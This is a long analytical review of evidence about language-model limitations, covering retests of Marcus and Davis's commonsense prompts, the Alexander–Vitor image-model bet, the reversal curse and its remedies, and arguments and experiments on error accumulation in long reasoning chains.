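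GPT-3's answers in 2020 varied between runs. In the full record, it passed the dining table prompt at the random setting by suggesting that the owner take the table apart. It also passed a prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette when it picked the most probable continuation. *GPT-3, Bloviator* printed only the failed run of each. Alexander retested the six published prompts and gave full marks on four, including these two, which the 2020 model had already been able to answer.

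With only six prompts, chance could also account for the rest. A model that passes each prompt half the time will pass at least four of the six about a third of the time. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the difference from GPT-2. If GPT-2 had about a 20% chance of passing each prompt, as its score on Marcus's pilot benchmark suggests, it would have passed five or more of the nine on a second attempt only about 2% of the time. This figure is rough because the benchmark used other questions, but it fits Marcus's own view that GPT-3 was the better model.

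Rerunning every prompt gives a better comparison. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) gave the new version 80 prompts and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, a success rate of 50%, against 45% in 2020. The new version also failed a problem that the 2020 model had solved, in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. The 2020 model correctly answered seven, and the 2022 model answered five.

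Davis and Marcus called the improvement slight on a strict scale, but their data can't rule out a larger one. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference between 45% and 50% is about seven percentage points, so the true change could have been a small decline or a gain of more than fifteen points. They graded the answers themselves, knowing which model had written them, and failed any answer with a clear error. One answer about soup failed although it was "fine except for the suggestion that you ask for a fork". They also said that the new version wrote far fewer bizarre answers and wandered off the subject less, which a strict count of successes would mostly miss.

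People impressed with GPT-3 chose their examples too. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a 2020 LessWrong discussion, includes a transcript in which GPT-3 plays Stephen Hawking and answers questions like those GPT-2 had failed.

The person who ran it reported that GPT-3 had handled all of them well, although it had counted eight cookies on three plates with one cookie each. Another participant got an impressive answer to a made-up logic problem on the first try, then got nonsense after running it several more times. Davis was more open about his choices than most. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), he describes his results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and says he left out about ten correct answers to one story.

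### GPT-4 and the published answers

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, someone gave it all fifteen prompts from Alexander's post, told it to complete them briefly, and judged every answer correct. Selection can't explain this result, because even a model that passed each prompt 80% of the time would get all fifteen right only about once in 28 attempts.

Contamination might explain the result. By 2023 these were some of the best-known mistakes in the field, and GPT-4 had very probably trained on pages that discussed them. Defenders of the result pointed out that those pages quoted GPT-3's wrong continuations, which would hardly teach a model the right ones. But a model could have learned the right answers from *GPT-3, Bloviator*, which explains under its dining table example that one should tip the table on its side or take off the legs, or from Alexander's post, which prints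 correct completions with a tick beside each.

One person reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. In 2022, Alexander had similarly tried a comparable example of his own alongside each of Marcus's. Both checks are evidence against simple memorization, though they were small and informal. All fifteen prompts were old failures, so this retest couldn't have detected a case like the frogs.

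### The Alexander–Vitor bet

Alexander's retest was part of an argument about image models. DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, usually drew the right objects but mixed up how they were related. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to build and understand wholes from their parts and the relations between them. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such mistakes. A reader called Vitor replied that the mistakes were "the very heart of the issue", because DALL-E 2 had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem would be as hard as building general intelligence.

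They bet $100 on five prompts:

- a library scene in stained glass, showing a woman and, on her shoulder, a raven carrying a key in its beak
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands

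On June 1, 2025, the image model Alexander chose as the best available would make ten pictures for each prompt. He would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disagreements. The pictures could show robots instead of people because some models refused to draw people.

Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed three of the five. His readers disagreed, so Surge AI, a company that employs people to label data and evaluate models, offered to judge. Its evaluators found no bell on any llama's tail. They couldn't recognize anyone in the basketball pictures as a farmer, and most of the balls weren't red. They passed only the cat picture. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

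| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, later cut to 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | 0 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

The 2024 round had the most careful judging. Two of DALL-E 3's fox pictures were nearly right, so Surge AI asked people who had not seen the prompt to describe them. In one, they saw a fox floating next to the astronaut rather than in the astronaut's arms, and in the other, a cherry or a tongue where the lipstick should have been. A judge who knows what a picture is meant to show can easily see it there, as Alexander had with the llama's bell.

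Surge AI's counts also show how lenient the terms were. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine pictures out of ten and the farmer in only two, but both scenes counted as passes because one correct picture was enough. A model that draws a scene correctly with probability $q$ will produce at least one correct picture in ten with probability $1-(1-q)^{10}$, which exceeds one half when $q$ is 7%. The bet therefore didn't test Marcus's main complaint, which was that models can't get scenes right reliably.

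GPT-4o, however, got all five scenes right on the first try, Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, after deciding that a basketball in a yellowish picture could count as red. Vitor had said that truly solving the problem would be as hard as general intelligence, so either GPT-4o had not truly solved it or Vitor had overestimated the difficulty.

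### Marcus's counterexamples and newer image models

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but did not accept that AI had mastered compositionality in images. He wrote that the five prompts had been public for three years and that developers can always add training data to fix a known problem. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel.

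The nature of Marcus's characters probably mattered more than how many there were. The scenes in the bet combined ordinary things in unusual ways, while most of his characters have the wrong number of some part. Training pictures overwhelmingly show dogs with four legs and people with two arms. GPT-4o may have been able to combine parts fairly well and still have reverted to the usual number, much as language models fall back on ordinary arithmetic when someone changes the rules. A prompt with more parts does give a model more chances to go wrong. If it got each character right 80% of the time, independently, all five would be right in only a third of its pictures. But GPT-4o's first picture had three of the five characters wrong, so an accumulation of rare slips isn't a good explanation.

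Marcus also reported evidence against his own position. GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, a prompt that wasn't one of the five in the bet. Alexander made up a harder prompt about a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven, and admitted that GPT-4o couldn't get it quite right. He compared this to a person trying to remember long instructions after hearing them once, and expected models to improve when they could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue. Both men found that GPT-4o could handle a few relations between objects but failed on crowded or abnormal scenes.

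Later image models seem to follow the same pattern, although the evidence is anecdotal. In *Nano Banana Pro*, the blogger minimaxir (2025) asked Google's Nano Banana model for several kittens, each with two eye colors matching the two colors of its fur, and specified their pose, placement and lighting. He judged that the model handled all of this easily. Its successor, Nano Banana 2, still had difficulty with abnormal anatomy. In *Nano Banana 2 Partially Passes the Seven-legged Spider Test*, Keleher found that it no longer added extra legs, as earlier models often had, but didn't cleanly remove one either. He called it a clear improvement. Neither test used Marcus's stage prompt, so we can't tell from them whether a newer model could draw his five characters.

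### Particular prompts and general phenomena

Since 2022, Marcus has given the same answer to the retests. He says the important question is whether the general phenomenon recurs, and that success on the particular prompts he and Davis tried does not settle it. He is right that a famous prompt is a poor test of a later model, and by 2023 the grape juice story was no longer a novel problem.

In 2025 Marcus cited a lesson from cognitive psychology that many different mechanisms can produce the same output, so a single output rarely tells us much about what produced it. If we therefore shouldn't infer mastery from a picture of a fox in lipstick, we should also be cautious about inferring a lack of understanding from "You are now dead." A single clear failure does refute the claim that a model has completely mastered a skill, whereas a single success can't establish it. But in 2020 Marcus claimed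 much more than a lack of complete mastery.

The phenomenon also has to be specific enough that it could disappear. Marcus's list from 2022 includes physical reasoning, social reasoning and non sequiturs, and almost any mistake fits one of these categories. He offered to bet that he and Davis, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, would find lots of such failures within a day. Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, declined the bet because he expected them to succeed. A critic who tries 100 prompts on a model that errs on 1% of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one error. Marcus forecast in 2025 that counterexamples would stay easy to find for years, but this could be true even of a very reliable model if the critic searches long enough. The rate of errors is a better measure, and Marcus mentioned it in 2022 when he allowed that GPT-4 might produce fewer "absolute howlers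 per attempt".

A model's success rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, against 63% for GPT-3. This was an informal test of one child, but nobody would conclude from her mistakes that she has no model of the world, or that she won't have one when she is older. Alexander suggested a more useful standard, which was whether a language model could beat a ten-year-old on this type of question. He gave a 66% chance that a model making few or no embarrassing errors of this kind would exist before 2030.

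Some skeptics would not change their minds however many failures later models fixed. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters ...*, Pinker doubted that each new GPT would avoid the blunders of the last, and added that even if it did, this would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence. He is right that it would not show this, since general intelligence involves much more than avoiding blunders. But anyone who takes the blunders as evidence that these systems lack understanding has to become less confident of that when the blunders go away.

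To show that a type of failure has gone, a tester would first have to define the range of prompts it covers, then draw new prompts from that range without looking at any model's answers. The sample should include prompts that older models passed, to reveal any backsliding, and the tester should run each prompt several times. People should attempt the same prompts, and the judges should not know who or what produced each answer. For compositionality, the tester should also vary the number of parts and relations. If a model's accuracy falls no faster than people's as scenes get more crowded, it would be hard to argue that the model can't compose. If a model fails none of 300 independent prompts, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate within that range is below 1%.

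The planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues use new problems and automatic checking, so they meet more of these conditions than any retest of Marcus's prompts. Common sense is much harder to test this way, because no program can generate stories about spoons and grape juice and then reliably grade the endings.

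## The reversal curse: facts learned in one direction only

People could dispute the marking of Marcus's prompts about soup and grape juice, but a question about who someone's mother is has one right answer. In 2023, such questions exposed a failure that researchers could reproduce with made-up facts. GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Tom Cruise when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) suspected in *The Reversal Curse* that the cause lay in how models learn. They found that a language model trained on "A is B" does not learn from this to answer "B is A".

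### Invented people and celebrities' parents

Berglund and colleagues needed facts that no model could have seen in the other order, so they had GPT-4 invent people such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these facts, continuing its training on a small amount of new text. For 30 of the people, every sentence put the name before the description, and for another 30 the description came first. The training text gave each fact in 30 wordings, and the test questions used new wordings.

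When the questions followed the order used in training, the largest GPT-3 gave the correct name for 96.7% of descriptions and the correct description for 50.0% of names. (A description is harder to reproduce word for word.) When the questions reversed that order, its accuracy for the same people was 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively.

A model might have learned a trace of the reversed fact, but not enough to answer. To check, the researchers compared the probability that GPT-3 gave to the right name with the probability it gave to a random name from the same set. They found no detectable difference at any of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. It also didn't help to add a third group of people whose facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn the pattern, to enlarge the dataset to 40,000 documents for the smallest GPT-3, or to use Meta's Llama models instead.

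The test on real people is less conclusive. Asked for a parent of each of 1,000 popular celebrities, GPT-4 was right 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Asked ten times for a child of each parent, it named the celebrity at least once for 33% of the pairs. The drop is larger than it looks, because the second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction. But OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid giving information about private individuals, and outsiders can't see how often its training text put the parent first. Llama base models, which haven't been trained to withhold such information, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

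The reversal curse gave skeptics much better evidence than a collection of odd completions. It resembles Marcus's 1998 experiment, in which networks trained on even numbers failed on odd ones. Some researchers who build language models took the result just as seriously. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues wrote that a child can learn the general rule from a few facts heard in both directions. They thought scaling alone was unlikely to solve the problem.

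### Why the order matters

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies". When the model predicts the title, it has already seen the composer's name, so training raises the probability of "Abyssal Melodies" given "Uriah Hawthorne". But the model predicts the name before the title appears, so training never raises the probability of "Uriah Hawthorne" given "Abyssal Melodies", the probability that matters when someone asks who composed the piece.

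Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, prove this for a very simple model, building on an earlier proof by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues. The model has a separate weight for every ordered pair of words. Call $Y_{B,A}$ the weight that makes $B$ more likely after $A$, and $Y_{A,B}$ the weight that makes $A$ more likely after $B$. If the model trains on the two-word text $AB$, its error is $L = -\ln p(B \mid A)$, and the effect of each weight on that error is

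$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{B,A}} = -\bigl(1 - p(B \mid A)\bigr), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{A,B}} = 0$$

The derivative with respect to $Y_{B,A}$ is negative, so training keeps increasing that weight and the probability of $B$ after $A$ approaches 1. The derivative with respect to $Y_{A,B}$ is zero, so that weight never changes. If the vocabulary has 50,000 words and all the weights start at zero, the probability of $A$ after $B$ stays at 1 in 50,000 however long training lasts.

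This proof does not cover large models, which have many layers and share parameters between words. Training a large model on "A is B" could in principle also add information about A to its representation of B. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this doesn't happen because each training step adjusts the model only to improve its current prediction, B, and not a later prediction of A. Roger Grosse and colleagues found independent evidence from pretraining. They estimated which training examples had most influenced the answers of models with up to 52 billion parameters, and examples with the words in the same order as the question and answer had far more influence than examples with the order reversed.

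Ordinary text partly hides the problem because writers mention well-known facts in both orders. But many facts appear only once or a few times even in a huge text collection, so Golovneva and colleagues expect the failure to persist even if a developer trains a model on the entire internet.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A model can use a fact stored in its weights during training or one given in its prompt. When Berglund and colleagues repeated their experiment with the statement in the prompt, the failure disappeared. GPT-3 scored 100% in both directions at every size except the smallest, which scored 96.7% in one direction.

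This test was easy, since the prompt included three solved examples and the model could succeed by copying the other half of the statement, so passing it doesn't show a deep grasp of logic. But even a model with 350 million parameters can work out that B is A when the statement is in its prompt, which makes it hard to argue that these models fail because they can't make the inference. The training procedure never applies that inference to the facts the model stores.

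Berglund and colleagues call this a failure of "meta-learning", meaning learning how facts tend to appear in text. If "A is B" appears in a large collection of text, "B is A" is more likely to appear there too, so a better learner would raise the probability of both after training on one. On this reading, the result supports Chollet's complaint more than Marcus's, because the model can apply the rule but learns inefficiently, needing both statements when one should be enough.

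Automatic reversal would also cause mistakes, since a dog is an animal but an animal need not be a dog. A good learner has to distinguish which relations can be reversed, and Jeon and colleagues leave open how a model learns this.

### Attempts to remove the curse

The most direct remedy is to supply the missing direction. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once as written and once in reverse. Reversing word by word turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so they also tried keeping names intact. In another version, they cut the text into random chunks of up to 25 tokens and reversed the order of the chunks. Fine-tuning on random chunks worked best. On invented people, the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters rose from 0% to 99% for producing names in the untrained direction, and from 4% to 70% for producing descriptions.

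The method produced smaller gains in pretraining. A model with 1.4 billion parameters pretrained this way named the celebrity child of 10.4% of parents within ten attempts, against 3.9% for an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation. In a test on invented biographies, models trained with the method could find a person's full name from several facts about that person, but almost never from the date of birth alone.

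Others changed what the model has to predict. Two 2023 proposals, BICO and BIRD, added training in both directions to ordinary next-word models. Golovneva and colleagues report that BICO helped. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained with BIRD is still constrained by the order in which it reads.

Masked diffusion models depart further from next-word training, because they learn to restore randomly hidden words in a text using the words on both sides. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, on facts about parents and children in one order only. The two models correctly answered 44% to 54% of the reversed questions, while three next-word models of similar or smaller size correctly answered 0.5% to 15.9%.

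Hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to predict A from B, but Jeon and colleagues argue that this explains only part of the improvement. In the training sentence B comes after the gap, while in the reversed question it comes before. In their simplified model, B's position affects how much attention the model pays to B, but not the weight leading from B to A. They tested this by changing how a one-layer model represents position. On sequences of ten tokens, its accuracy on reversed questions was 11.5% with one scheme, 43.1% with another and 99.8% with a third. A failure that looks like a basic gap in reasoning therefore depends heavily on how the network represents position. However, *Factual Access States* cites recent analyses that still find the failure in masked diffusion models.

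The most surprising remedy keeps next-word training and never shows the model a reversed fact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, paired 100 husbands and wives at random and fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on questions and answers that amounted to these statements:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
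- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The last two are true by definition and add no information about who is married to whom. When the model trained only on who each woman's husband was, it got almost none of the reversed questions right. With the added statements, and with the informative one repeated six times, it correctly named the wives of about 50% of the husbands. This is probably because "Alice's husband" and "Bob" share a name in the training text, so what the model learns about the wife of "Alice's husband" carries over to Bob's wife.

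Ma and colleagues say this challenges the view that the curse is a fundamental limit of next-word models. They prove that even a one-layer model can avoid it, assuming the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites. The recipe is also fragile in practice. A simpler version that replaced the second statement with "The name of Alice is Alice" failed completely. Accuracy was close to 100% when names were single tokens but only 10% when they were three tokens long, and many real names and titles are longer than that. The model also tended to take a shortcut and answer that Bob's wife is Bob.

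### One fact or two entries

Even when a remedy works, the model may not have stored a single fact that it can look up from either end. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked inside two models trained with hidden words and found little sign that they had. The models were BERT-Large, an older model that reads in both directions, and Google's Gemma-3 4B, a next-word model that the researchers trained to reconstruct texts with gaps. On invented celebrities, BERT-Large answered 86.4% of the reversed questions and Gemma 45.0%. Both fell to 0% when the training never hid the name at the start of the fact, so the models could answer in reverse only if their training had made them predict that name.

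They then compared the models' internal activity on a fact and on its reverse. If the two directions drew on one stored fact, the activity should have been more alike than for two unrelated facts. In BERT-Large it was about as different as for unrelated facts, and the activity for the reverse was not close to that for the original in either model. They also looked for a consistent step leading from any fact to its reverse, but a simple classifier could not reliably tell such steps from the differences between other pairs of facts. They concluded that the models had stored each direction separately.

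The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link may exist. Still, the result fits the theory of Jeon and colleagues, in which the path from A to B and the path from B to A use different weights, and training with hidden words adjusts both. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, separate storage also means that editing a fact inside a model may change the answer in one direction but not the other.

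### Current models, reasoning and search

Frontier models still show the effect when they have to answer without reasoning first. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Direct questions asked for the part of a fact that comes later in the Wikipedia text, and reverse questions asked for the part that comes first. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and had it complete the statement or answer a question about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When GPT-5 answered without reasoning, it recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse questions. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions.

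With reasoning, GPT-5's gap shrank from nine percentage points to two. It isn't obvious why reasoning should help, since these facts need no chain of deductions. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that models retrieve related facts as they write, which makes the answer easier to reach. They also found that a model is more likely to answer wrongly if it invents a false fact while reasoning. A model can also propose candidates and check each one in the direction it learned. For example, if asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, it can list some bands and consider where each one first played.

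Calderon and colleagues argue that the curse is a problem of recall and that the models store the association in both directions. Their main evidence is that reverse questions are no harder than direct ones when the model can choose from four answers. But the list gives the model the name it would otherwise have to produce. If Oasis is an option, the model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk, which is the direction in the text. The multiple-choice results are therefore equally consistent with facts being stored in only one direction.

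We also can't use the nine-point gap to judge whether the training method has improved since 2023, because Wikipedia facts often appear elsewhere in the opposite order. Fine-tuning a model on facts in one order is a stricter test, and it still showed the curse in 2026. Jeon and colleagues tested Qwen-3.5 4B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, this way. It learned the trained direction almost perfectly but answered at most 3% of the reversed questions correctly. They limited its answers to 32 tokens, which left no room for long reasoning.

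Reasoning thus compensates for the problem when the model answers, but doesn't change what the model learned in training. Web search should do the same, since it puts a page containing the fact into the prompt, and models can easily reverse a fact given in the prompt. Calderon and colleagues tested models without search, and the newest models they tested were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, so their figures don't measure how often users of the latest systems would notice the problem.

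### Whether people show it too

People also find some things harder to recall in reverse. Berglund and colleagues give the alphabet as an example and cite studies in which people recalled sequences less well backwards than forwards. Golovneva and colleagues illustrate the curse with the American national anthem. GPT-4 correctly gave the line that follows "our flag was still there" but gave the wrong line when asked what comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave". Many people who know the song would have to sing it from the start to find out, much as a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Calderon and colleagues draw a similar comparison with having a name on the tip of one's tongue.

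These studies are mostly about sequences, but the curse also affects simple statements about who someone is. Berglund and colleagues assume that a person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can say who the first woman in space was. They didn't test people, but they know of no human ordering effect as severe as the one they measured in models. Someone who had read 30 times that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies" would almost certainly do better than chance if asked who composed it. This may be partly because people can reverse a sentence while thinking about it and then remember both versions. A model can also reverse a sentence that is in its prompt, but ordinary training doesn't store the result.

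### The curse as a test of steps 2 and 3

Step 2 of the skeptics' argument holds that a failure shows a missing ability. The reversal curse supports this step better than any altered problem or hand-picked prompt, because the researchers controlled what the models had trained on, ruled out awkward wording as the cause, measured probabilities as well as answers, and could explain the result. But the missing ability is narrow. Next-word training on a fact in one order does not make that fact available in the other order, and we can infer little from this about how well a model reasons with facts in its prompt.

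Good evidence also supports step 3, the claim that scaling will not supply what is missing. A GPT-3 model did no better on reversed facts than one 500 times smaller. More recent results from Calderon and colleagues suggest the same for recall in general. As Google's Gemma 3 grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts it had failed to store fell from 85% to 23%, but a growing share of its remaining errors came from facts it had stored but could not recall.

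The inference from this failure to long timelines is much weaker. Within about three years, researchers had found several ways to reduce the curse, some of which required only different training text. Meanwhile, models built on next-word pretraining went from failing disguised planning problems to rivaling specialized planners. The curse didn't prevent this because the facts of a planning problem are given in the prompt rather than recalled from training. To argue for long timelines from a missing ability, a skeptic would have to show that general intelligence depends on that ability and that reasoning or search can't make up for it. The best candidate is the one Chollet proposes, the ability to learn efficiently, since a system that must see every fact in both orders learns less from each page than a person does.

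## Errors in long chains of reasoning

Reasoning at length helps a model get around the reversal curse, but each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. LeCun has argued since 2023 that such mistakes must ruin any long answer from an autoregressive model, which predicts each token from the tokens before it. He still called these models "doomed" at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. This argument is separate from his claim that text can't teach a model about the physical world. If the argument were sound, it would establish step 3 by simple algebra, because no amount of training would make long outputs reliable.

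### LeCun's formula

LeCun pictures the possible answers to a question as a tree that branches at every token, with only some branches leading to correct answers. In a thread that the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he writes $e$ for the probability that a token leaves the correct part of the tree. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

If $e$, the probability that each token makes the answer wrong, is 0.01, the answer has a 37% chance of being correct after 100 tokens and a 0.7% chance after 500. LeCun accepts that training can reduce $e$, but he thinks the problem will remain as long as language models are autoregressive.

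The algebra is right if the error rate is constant, errors are independent and the model never recovers from a mistake. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a page on a Stanford website, lists these assumptions. LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that independence was a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). But the assumption about recovery matters more. If a model catches and corrects nine errors in ten, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and it gets through 500 steps about 61% of the time.

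Whether a model can recover from an error depends partly on what counts as its answer. If the answer is a list of moves, a wrong move in the list stays wrong, but a reasoning model can write down a wrong step and correct it when only the final answer has to be right. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a recent theoretical version of the argument, excludes such corrections by assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

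A constant error rate is doubtful too. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, because grammar and context largely settle the others. This slows the decline in accuracy only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, since ten tokens with a 5% risk each are about as likely to produce an error as 500 with a 0.1% risk. Errors can also become more frequent as the text gets longer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on repetitive tasks can fall faster than the formula predicts, dropping sharply at a characteristic length.

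Even if its assumptions hold, the formula doesn't imply a maximum length. A model with error rate $e$ per step has a 50% chance of completing about $0.69/e$ steps without a mistake, so halving the error rate doubles that number. Models would remain unable to produce long correct outputs only if training stopped reducing $e$, and the formula doesn't imply that it will.

### Multiplication and logic puzzles

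Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, provided experiments and a more careful version of the theory. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers only 59% of the time. The researchers also tested models on logic puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, and on choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing any two that are next to each other. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew.

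Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The model became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when they taught it to write out the steps. They then tried much longer training runs, which cost about $90,000 and did not improve its results on the larger problems.

Dziri and colleagues checked each step of the models' written working to find where they went wrong. Steps that carried over an earlier wrong number usually outnumbered steps with a new mistake. This fits LeCun's picture of one error spoiling everything after it. But when the fine-tuned GPT-3 correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, its working contained at least one error 82.3% of the time. The researchers attribute this to memorization. These errors also mean the written working was a poor guide to how the model got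 its answers.

Their theory allows for recovery. Suppose a correct intermediate result becomes wrong at the next step with probability $\epsilon$, and a wrong one becomes right again with probability $c$. The probability $s_n$ of being right after $n$ steps is then

$$s_n = (1-\epsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

which settles at $c/(c+\epsilon)$ as $n$ grows. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $c = 0.0001$, the long-run success rate is about 1%. With $c = 0.09$, it is 90%, however long the task. Dziri and colleagues assumed that $c$ is tiny because they had in mind a model that gets back to the right number by luck. That was reasonable for a model that writes its working once and never looks back. Nothing in the proof is specific to language models, and it would apply equally to a person with a pencil who never checked anything.

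### Apple's puzzles and the replies

Reasoning models do check their work, so they were a better test of whether errors must accumulate. In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many readers took as confirmation that errors must accumulate. The researchers gave models four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily larger. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks, the puzzle takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves.

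Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt made little difference.

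The collapse looks more sudden than it is, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and collapsed at nine. If its error rate per move were constant, it would solve $0.182^2$, or about 3%, of its attempts with nine disks, and could easily have no successes in 25 attempts.

Other results don't fit a constant error rate per move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed an 11-move puzzle about ferrying three actors and their three agents across a river, making its first error as early as move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of the river puzzle are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them. If so, familiarity with a puzzle affected the results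 more than its length did.

The best-known reply is Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which the language model Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Lawsen also argued that models stop early to keep their answers short, and quoted model output to that effect. When he asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials to draw firm statistical conclusions.

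In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than twelve disks. The rest of their results mostly hold up against these objections. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so a list of moves for eight disks would take about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000. He concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. Models also typically made their first error, an illegal move, around move 40 of the 255, which stopping early to save space wouldn't explain.

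The program is weaker evidence than it looks, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and a model may have memorized one. It still suggests that the models knew the method but had trouble carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether models could carry it out themselves, and that letting a model run a program would be like letting a student use software in a calculus exam. Their test is a fair way to study unaided reasoning, but it doesn't predict well what a system with a computer can do.

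"The Illusion of Thinking" claims that models fail even when told the algorithm. This is convincing for the Tower of Hanoi but much less so for the paper's puzzle about swapping two sets of checkers. The algorithm supplied for that puzzle tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution.

In the same experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often recovered from errors on moderately difficult puzzles, where it usually wrote wrong solutions in its reasoning before it found a correct one. On the hardest puzzles, it often settled on an early wrong solution and never recovered.

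### A million moves without an error

Five months later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reported a perfect solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the model would have made about a thousand mistakes.

They split the task so that each call to the model produced a single move. For every move, the software sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, the wrong one wins with probability

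$$\frac{(1-p)^3}{p^3 + (1-p)^3}$$

which is about one in a billion for $p = 0.999$. The chance of any error in the whole solution is then about 0.1%. The software also threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model was often confused when it produced them.

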